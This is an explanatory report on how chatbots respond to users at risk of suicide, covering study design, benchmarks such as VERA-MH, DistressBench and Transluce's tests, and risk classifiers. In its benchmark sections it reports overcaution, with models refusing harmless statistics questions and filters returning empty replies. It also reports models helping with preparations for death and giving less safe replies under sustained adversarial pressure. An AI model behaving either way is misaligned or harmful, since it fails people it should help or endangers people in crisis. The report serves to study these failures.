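A study comparing suicide deaths among chatbot users and non-users would have to be enormous. At the global suicide rate, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 users and 260,000 comparable non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk. To detect a 10% increase, they would need more than 18 million people in each group. They would need far fewer participants if they studied suicide attempts, or people already at high risk, because the outcome would be more common.

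Users and non-users would still differ in other ways, so the most convincing evidence might come from companies releasing updates to some users before others. If OpenAI gave a safer version to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early, researchers could attribute any later difference in hospital visits for self-harm between the halves to the update. This would be more informative than comparing the months before and after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, because suicide rates also change with the seasons. However, it would measure the effect of one version compared with another, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

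Doctors could improve their records much sooner. The clinicians who reported the case of manic psychosis suggest asking patients which chatbots they use, how often, for what purpose, and how chatbot use affects their work and relationships. If the Danish services had asked every patient these questions, the researchers would have known how many used chatbots and could have compared those patients with the rest.

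### Deaths that did not happen

Lawsuits and patient records are also more likely to document harm than benefit. If a chatbot persuades someone to wake a relative or wait until morning, there is no death for a court to examine and usually no note in a medical file. The 30 Replika users who credited the app with preventing a suicide attempt are a rare exception, but their accounts, like the families' complaints, can't prove that the chatbot caused the outcome.

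Averages can hide harm. Suppose a chatbot prevents 60 suicides a year among a large group of vulnerable users and causes 50 others. There would be ten fewer deaths overall, and a study of the whole group would probably show a slight benefit or no effect. Yet 50 families would have lost someone because of the chatbot, and the overall benefit would not invalidate their claims. It also would not justify leaving the product unchanged if a different design could have prevented those 50 deaths and still saved the other 60 people.

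## How do chatbots answer people who may be suicidal?

In tests published in 2026, the newest chatbots almost never encouraged suicide, and most recognised an open statement of suicidal intent. They did worse when the user only hinted at it or asked for help with a task that could be part of preparing to die. They also often recognised a crisis but gave incomplete directions for getting help. These tests put many chatbots through similar situations and count how often each one replies well, whereas lawsuits start from conversations that ended badly. None of the tests measured what happened to a real user afterwards.

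### How researchers build the tests

The simplest tests send every chatbot the same list of messages, each in a new conversation, and score the replies. Researchers can repeat a message many times to see how much the answers vary. But people rarely disclose everything at once. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, argues that recognising a single, explicit crisis does not prove that a chatbot responds safely in realistic conversations.

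Multi-turn tests come closer to real use. In some, clinicians write all the user's messages in advance. These messages sound believable, but they can't be adapted to the chatbot's replies, so a good question may go unanswered. In other tests, such as SIM-VAIL, a model plays the user and responds to the chatbot's latest message. This simulated user can calm down, get angry or reveal more when asked, but each chatbot then faces a slightly different conversation, and the model may play the user badly.

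*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that its first simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers told later versions to end the conversation once the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many then left in apparent frustration. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of conversations with adolescents, four clinicians compared models that could play the teenager, without knowing which model was which. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra based on this comparison, which covered only ten conversations.

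Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so they usually help write the scoring rules (the rubric) and score a sample. A judge model scores the rest. Researchers then measure how closely the judge and the clinicians agree, using a statistic that accounts for agreement by chance. One such statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

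High agreement between the judge and clinicians shows that they apply the rubric in much the same way, but if the rubric rewards the wrong thing, both will reward it. The judge may also be an older or smaller model than the one it is grading. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses the mental health questions from an OpenAI medical test, the judges included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol.

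### What the 2025 tests found

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of chatbots with clinicians' judgement by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or did something else, such as declining or suggesting a helpline.

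The chatbots' responses matched the experts' judgments at the extremes. None of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, a high-risk question was about as likely to get a direct answer as a low-risk one. Claude was the most likely to answer directly and Gemini by far the least likely.

The RAND team measured whether a chatbot answered, which is only a rough guide to whether it helped, because a direct answer to a medium-risk question might be careful and kind while an indirect one might be a curt refusal. The team also asked the questions without any prior conversation, but the same question can mean something different coming from a student writing an essay than from someone who has just said they feel like a burden.

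In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led team tested language models for stigma as well as inappropriate replies. They gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for instance, how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they fear being judged, so this stigma could do harm even when the chatbot recognises a crisis.

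In a second experiment, the researchers sent chatbots messages containing signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other symptoms. When a message mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question, some chatbots missed the suicidal meaning and answered the question. Human therapists replied appropriately more often than the models. DHInsights reports that newer and larger models did not consistently do better than smaller or older ones.

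In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that assesses technology for young people, reported that chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly. In its tests, chatbots still consistently missed warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Companies have since replaced the chatbot versions in all three studies, so these findings do not describe current products.

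### Transluce: encouragement is rare, but help with tasks is not

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases. The variants included models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

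Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory, and clinicians may reasonably disagree about how harmful they are. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real conversations about mental health, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic.

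Recent models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it directly, and they connected users with human support much more often than models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often. The rate in simulated conversations ranged from about 2% to 36% across the newest models, compared with 69% to 82% across GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user. In rarer cases, they helped with practical preparations for death, such as messages to loved ones. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still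 help with the task".

Stories about suicide can be harmless or valuable. A novelist may need to write about a character's suicide, and a bereaved person may want to write about a brother's. A chatbot that refused every such request would fail these people, and someone writing about their own pain might conclude that the subject is forbidden. The danger is that the chatbot will keep writing the story after the conversation has given it good reason to ask whether the story is about the user.

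Axios also reports that chatbots increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A chatbot might urge someone to seek support and then supply the troubling material they wanted. This is some improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. But anyone checking only for a helpline number would wrongly count such a reply as safe.

A test that averages scores for different behaviours can overrate such mixed replies. A reply that is warm, recognises distress and names a crisis line, but also helps with the dangerous task, could score high on average even though a clinician would reject it outright. Transluce measures each behaviour separately, which keeps the harmful part visible.

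Transluce also compared the developer and consumer versions of models. Most researchers use a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, while most people use an app, which may add instructions, filters or pop-up notices. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. Transluce could not compare the two versions of older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in their makers' apps.

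If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each model variant would have about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. That is enough to detect a common pattern but could easily miss a reply that goes badly wrong once in a few thousand conversations. Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to get special access, and published a template of these agreements along with the transcripts, simulated users and scores. OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time.

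### VERA-MH: a rubric for a whole conversation

VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, tests only how chatbots handle suicide risk. Most of its developers work for Spring Health, an American mental health company. The current version has 100 simulated users: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The users also differ in how openly they talk about suicide, how isolated they are and whether they can get care. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user.

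The rubric covers five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour: whether it notices possible risk, asks directly about it, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and is clear about its limits as an AI. The judge rates each aspect as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm. If the user shows no sign of risk, the judge marks the remaining aspects "not relevant".

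The judge reaches these ratings by answering up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failings. Under "guides to human care", for example, failing to give crisis resources when the person needs them is rated as having high potential for harm, while giving more resources than anyone could take in is rated suboptimal. The first failing the judge finds settles the rating for that aspect, so a warm sentence elsewhere cannot improve it. Developers can also see which question the chatbot failed.

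In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version of the test against clinicians. They generated 90 conversations from ten user profiles, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the chatbots. Six clinicians rated the conversations, three per conversation, without knowing which chatbot was in each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on about three-quarters of the individual ratings.

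The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. This is unsurprising because a majority vote removes some individual quirks. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well those users showed the intended level of risk and openness. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

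VERA-MH scores each aspect separately and gives no overall score. For each aspect, Belli and colleagues first report how many conversations were not relevant, then the percentage of the rest that received each of the three ratings. If 180 of 200 conversations called for guidance to human care and the chatbot followed best practice in 90 of them, it would score 50% for best practice on that aspect. Someone comparing chatbots can then see whether one detects risk but fails to ask about it, which a single average would hide.

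The published comparison covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, all of which have successors. It uses only the text each model produces through the API, so it excludes pop-up notices and any system that brings in a human. Each conversation also starts without memory of earlier ones, whereas some people return to a chatbot that remembers their past conversations.

### Explicit messages and subtle ones

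*Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, tested replies to individual messages in a wider range of crises. The researchers selected 2,046 user messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort these into suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking and no crisis. They chose this model because its labels had matched those of human experts best on a separate set of 206 messages.

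Five models answered every message three times, for a total of 30,690 replies. A judge model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that the team's psychologists and other experts designed. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp very rarely gave harmful replies. GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. Inappropriate or harmful replies were a particular problem for messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

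Several models handled explicit disclosures consistently, but all five did poorly with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk. They also relied on stock phrases and often misread the user's circumstances. GPT-4o mini had been the best at labelling crises but did badly as a chatbot, which suggests that a model can recognise a type of danger when told to look for it and still answer badly in conversation. All five are now out of date, and several were small or fast versions that may differ from the models in the main apps.

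Clinicians at Mpathic, a Seattle company, found much the same contrast in longer conversations. For their suicide test, described in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

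Hints about suicide are hard for people to interpret too. "I won't need the car next month" could mean a new job in another city or a plan to die. In a fixed test, the test writer knows which meaning is intended and scores the chatbot accordingly. A chatbot talking to a stranger has to ask, and a test that scores only one reply may not show how the chatbot would have responded to the answer.

### Spotting distress without finishing the job

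*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The article appears to be based on DistressBench, a test from the AI data company Scale AI. DistressBench gives the most detailed picture of this failure, which is real but less stark than the headlines suggest.

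For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user writes once in 299 of these conversations and three times in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria on average for judging the chatbot's reply, such as whether it asks if the person is safe or names a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of these lists from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more.

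Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20, according to its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a conversation had four criteria with weights of 20, 15, 10 and 5, a reply that missed only the one weighted 15 would score 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. Three judge models voted on whether a reply met each criterion. Their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

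The median score of the 25 models was 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, ahead of the newer Muse Spark 1.3 with 84.9%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, largely because it often failed to recognize that the user was in crisis. Replies that clinicians had written or revised with the criteria in front of them scored 98.7%. This shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how well clinicians would do without seeing them.

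| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The same model scored best in five of the seven rows. Most models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at calming the situation. The disclaimer figure deserves less attention because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, even if a clinician would not have thought to include one.

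The 35% figure in headlines comes from 36,337 scored conversations in which models met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they missed at least one criterion about resources. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) presents this as a failure to refer users to resources such as hotlines, but a model could miss a criterion by naming a general helpline when the clinician wanted a more suitable one. The figure is also a percentage of conversations, not of chatbots as the title says.

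Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations at random to see what was missing. The chatbot had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and none in 5.5%. In 77%, it had named a crisis line or emergency services. If those shares hold for the rest, the models gave no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised a crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). They gave none in the final reply in about 6%.

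The score is based only on the chatbot's final reply. That is fair if people most need a route to help at the end of a conversation, but in 21% of the multi-turn cases the chatbot had offered one earlier and left it out of the final reply. Repeating it might be useful, or it might only irritate people, as it did one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents.

The test also favours long replies, which have more room to meet criteria. This appears to explain part of Muse Spark 1.2's lead. The model led on five of the seven measures and typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. A simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words. A reply would lose marks on VERA-MH for giving help in an overwhelming form, so the same answer could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

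To find out why models leave these things out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own replies alongside replies that met a criterion they had missed. For 85% of the missed criteria, by weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what to look for, but did not rate it as the better message to send. Lack of ability therefore explains little of the gap. The models' standards for a good reply seem to differ from the clinicians', though models also tend to favour their own writing. The experiment can't establish whether the models or the clinicians are right in a particular case.

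Rein and colleagues report that separate work by Bentley's team, which used different conversations and a different rubric, also found models better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from one unusual set of criteria. In DistressBench, models did no better when the user was planning or carrying out harm than when the user was only contemplating it.

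### When caution gets in the way

A chatbot can also fail by treating harmless questions as dangerous. In the RAND study, Gemini often declined to answer even very-low-risk questions, such as requests for basic statistics about suicide. A student, a journalist or a worried parent might ask for such statistics. Someone with suicidal thoughts might also ask for them to test whether the subject is safe to raise, and a refusal could persuade them that it is not.

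Filters can also block the wrong conversations. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide. DistressBench scores an empty reply as zero because it leaves an angry or frightened person without an answer, whereas a test that checked only for harmful content would count it as safe.

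Measuring false alarms requires conversations with users who are not at risk of suicide. VERA-MH includes ten such users and rates it as suboptimal when a chatbot wrongly flags them. With two conversations each, there are only 20, so a chatbot that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. DistressBench includes only people in distress, so a chatbot could score well on it and still ask about suicide whenever someone complained about a bad day at work.

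False alarms are usually less serious than missing a person in danger, and asking about suicide does not seem to give people the idea. A false alarm does more harm when the chatbot stops helping. Models differ in whether they invite someone to keep talking after that person discloses suicidal thoughts, and Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* says more research is needed on which approach is safer.

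### Does a good score mean a safer user?

Several steps connect a chatbot's score to a user's safety, and researchers have tested only the early ones. They have shown that judge models can apply a rubric much as clinicians do, but they have weaker evidence that simulated users behave like real people. Rein and colleagues found only a weak link between DistressBench scores and clinicians' overall view of whether a reply was adequate, and they do not claim that the scores correlate with real-world harm.

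Testing only a chatbot's replies doesn't show how they affect the person. A rubric gives points for suggesting a crisis line because clinicians expect that to help, but none of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported calling one after talking to a chatbot. A chatbot that always names the right service but gets nobody to use it could therefore score higher than one that persuades more people to wake a friend.

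Small tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot did nothing harmful in any of VERA-MH's 180 conversations with users at risk. By the same 3/*n* rule that applied to the Kai trial, its true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 1.7%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them had one such conversation, up to 20,000 conversations a week could be harmful. The real number might be far smaller, but 180 conversations are too few to tell.

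Developers can also improve a chatbot's score without making it safer in general, because a model trained on a published test may learn little beyond how to score well on it. *K-Bench* argues for keeping operational test materials protected for this reason, and Scale AI is withholding half of DistressBench's conversations. VERA-MH's code and rubric are public, so anyone can check or improve them, but a company could also tune a model to them. Its simulated users produce new conversations each time, which makes answers harder to memorise, but a model could still learn the rubric.

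Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. Scores are more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot before release, when the company can still fix the problems the test finds. A poor result is also easier to interpret than a good one. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, even though clinicians had written a crisis into every conversation, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with someone who is trying to hide their distress.

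## How is rising risk detected in a long conversation?

To detect rising risk, a chatbot has to connect a person's latest message with earlier ones. For example, someone who asks, "Can you help me write an ad? I need to find a good home for my dog by the weekend," may be moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets. But if they wrote an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without them, the same request could be part of preparing to die. Companies use several systems to connect messages in this way, and each can miss people in danger or wrongly flag others.

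### From a message to an alert

The chatbot's own model processes the message along with as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, so the earlier remark can affect its reply. Developers can also tell the model which combinations of signs to look for. Sona, the mental health chatbot in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, had instructions to ask directly about safety when a user showed a combination of indirect signs, such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden or giving possessions away. The request about the dog might not have prompted that question by itself, but it should have after the earlier remark.

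Companies also use risk classifiers, which are separate models that scan messages for signs of a particular danger. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has one that detects suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach human support. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once for different kinds of harm, and can use a flag to change how Claude responds. A separate classifier may still detect danger after the chatbot has started to go along with the user's way of thinking.

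A classifier that sees only the latest message would probably treat the request about the dog as harmless. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tests a Sword Health system that also uses earlier messages. A small, fast classifier reads the conversation so far and labels the new message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it detects possible danger, a slower reasoning model checks whether the danger is real, which helps to exclude figures of speech and accounts of past events. If that model confirms the danger, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its reply.

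In a study of Sona, researchers added a classifier that read the whole transcript after each conversation, with up to five summaries of earlier conversations as background. The summaries could not trigger an alert unless the current conversation also contained evidence of risk, so one bad week would not keep causing alerts. A clinician then judged how serious each alert was. Waiting until the conversation ends gives the classifier the most context, but the alert comes too late to change what the chatbot says in that conversation.

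Human review also takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a person OpenAI may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger. When the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff review the case. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. In Coppersmith and colleagues' study, periods of severe suicidal desire lasted 1.4 hours on average, so even a review that meets the target could take up most of a typical period.

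### Why scattered hints are hard to detect

A statement such as "I'm planning to kill myself" is strong evidence of risk on its own, but a hint is weak evidence unless it is combined with others. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and three different hints are each five times as common among them as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, one hint raises the chance that a user is at risk to about 0.75%. All three together raise it to about 16%, if the hints occur independently within each group. A classifier that judges each message separately would estimate the risk at about 0.75% each time, and could flag none of the three hints.

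The data researchers use to develop detectors may contain few indirect hints of suicidal thoughts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, point out that people often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways in private, while existing datasets come mainly from public forums where people ask for help. A model trained on those posts may therefore be best at recognising people who are already open about their suicidal thoughts.

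Many detectors also output only "yes" or "no". *Beyond the Flag* (2026) argues that this puts passive suicidal thoughts in the same category as active planning by someone who has the means to act. If a user moves from the first to the second during an evening, the detector outputs "yes" throughout and misses the rise in danger.

The direction of a conversation can matter more than any one message in it. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of a person who describes self-harm as the only way to stop their thoughts, then gradually starts to name alternatives. They are moving towards safety, though a filter might flag several of their messages. Another conversation could start as small talk and become steadily more dangerous without the filter flagging any message.

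Clinicians disagree about when risk begins. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations for Areias and colleagues. When at least two of them found risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same turn in 61% of cases and more than one turn apart in 25%. The Sword Health system flagged 92% of the risky conversations at some point, but only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists considered risky. Some of that gap reflects the psychologists' disagreements, but the system also first flagged risk two or more turns late in 21% of risky conversations.

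### Why safe replies can weaken

A chatbot that notices danger early may still respond unsafely later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models replied safely 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but as little as 15% of the time late in conversations where the user kept pressuring them.

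A model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by having Claude models take over partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them inappropriate, but the model being tested treated them as its own. Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

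Emotional subjects may also change how a model behaves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured internal activity in three open-weight models to see how close each stayed to the helpful assistant persona it had learned in training. The models stayed close to this persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted from it during therapy-like conversations and emotional disclosures. Models that had drifted further were more likely to give harmful replies. Drift depended mostly on the user's latest message, which suggests that the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. The conversations had at most 15 turns, so the study does not show how models behave after hours of emotional conversation.

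Models can also reason less well when information arrives in pieces. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. The models became less accurate and less able to resist wrong suggestions, with average losses of up to 30%. Detecting scattered hints of suicide risk also requires a model to avoid concluding too early and to revise its judgment later, though the study's questions were not about suicide.

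### Forty-nine models and eight clinicians

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct test of whether long conversations make suicidal thoughts harder to detect. The researchers preregistered the study, which means they set out their methods in advance. This makes it harder to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

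One study used 400 statements validated by clinicians, some containing suicidal ideation and some not. It inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The models gave about 1.4 million answers.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases flagged):

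F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. Someone who caught 90% of the real cases, and whose flags were correct 82% of the time, would score about 0.86.

The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. Scores fell in every family of models as the conversation got longer, although larger and newer models did better. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. A hospital choosing a detector for this task would therefore have good reason to prefer one of those eight to an average clinician, but it should not rely on a score from short prompts.

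Kalinich and colleagues then tested 12 of the best models with up to 1,500 turns of different kinds of conversation. The content of the conversation, not its length alone, explained the changes in score. Scores fell most after adversarial material, which is designed to undermine a model's safeguards.

Repeating the original instructions after therapy transcripts raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89% of the lost performance. After adversarial material, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%. In ordinary therapy talk, then, the models seem mostly to have still been able to do the task but to have needed the instructions repeated. Developers could easily reduce this problem by restating a classifier's instructions every time it checks a conversation.

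The study tested whether a model is more likely to miss a telling statement in a long conversation. It did not test whether a model can recognise risk from several hints that mean little separately. The models were also set the task of looking for such statements, whereas a chatbot helping with an advert for a dog has a different task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that a model may respond differently to a conversation it took part in than to the same messages pasted into a single prompt. F1 combines two kinds of error, so a lower score does not show whether a model missed more people or raised more false alarms.

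Areias and colleagues found no decline as conversations got longer, but only 47 of the conversations in that analysis had 19 or more turns, so their result provides little evidence about a conversation of 200 turns.

### Carrying a warning into later conversations

The person with the dog might mention suicide on Monday and ask for the advert in a new conversation on Friday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation to recognise that an ordinary-looking request needs more care.

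OpenAI limits the summaries to rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. It keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ChatGPT. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long to take it into account. OpenAI did not say whether users can read and correct the summaries.

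In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates to ChatGPT increased the rate of safe responses by 50%. In tests across several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant, the increase was 39%. These are relative gains on difficult cases that OpenAI designed itself. OpenAI did not publish the starting or final rates, so the 50% increase could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate in that test cannot have been above 67%, because the final rate would then exceed 100%.

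That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 tests were harder. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT responds safely in everyday use.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect later conversations. For example, if a user was writing a novel and a summary described their character as the user, ChatGPT might be needlessly cautious for as long as the summary lasted. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries.

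### Twenty thousand real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) examined how detection worked with real users in 20,000 conversations with Ash, the Slingshot AI chatbot that Hull and colleagues had also studied. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their data. Ash's model is trained to offer crisis resources when it recognises risk. An independent classifier also checks what users write, and displays a banner if a slower model confirms the danger.

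To find cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran another language model over every conversation four times. It marked 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the classifier had flagged 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash had offered crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. The remaining three involved possible self-injury but no suicidal thoughts. In one, Ash had persuaded the user to contact another person but had not named a helpline.

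The classifier was therefore far from sufficient by itself. Even if all 456 of its flags were correct, it caught at most 85% of the real cases among the marked conversations. One user had explained to Ash a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, using no words that would have alarmed a stranger, the classifier missed it. Ash, which had the earlier explanation to draw on, interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

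Three misses in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, but most of those conversations probably involved no risk. Among the 800 that the language model marked, the rate was 0.38%. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody reviewed the other 19,200, which is where the subtlest hints would be. They also counted a case as handled if Ash offered crisis resources, whether or not the user contacted anyone. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot AI.

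The researchers did not measure false alarms, and Ash seems very cautious. When they gave it the RAND team's questions, it directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk ones, while three versions of GPT-5 always answered them. The researchers attribute some of Ash's safety to its training on psychotherapy data. But *Beyond the Flag* cites a comparison of 127 open-weight models on three tasks, including detecting suicidal ideation, in which versions tuned for mental health were not reliably better than the models they came from.

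### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk (0.15%, the same share as in OpenAI's weekly estimate). It catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

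Only about 12% of the alarms are correct (1,350 ÷ 11,335) because so few people are at risk. Algorithms that predict suicide have the same problem. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger than the 150 this one misses.

The first response to a flag should therefore do little harm when the flag is wrong. If the police visited everyone flagged in this example, 88 of every 100 visits would be to people who were not at risk. A banner would only irritate those people briefly. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss Claude's banner, that it will not reappear for about two hours, and that it has no consequences for their accounts. The company would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss someone. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its detection also deliberately covers fiction about suicide and worries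 about another person, so many banners will appear for users who are not at risk themselves.

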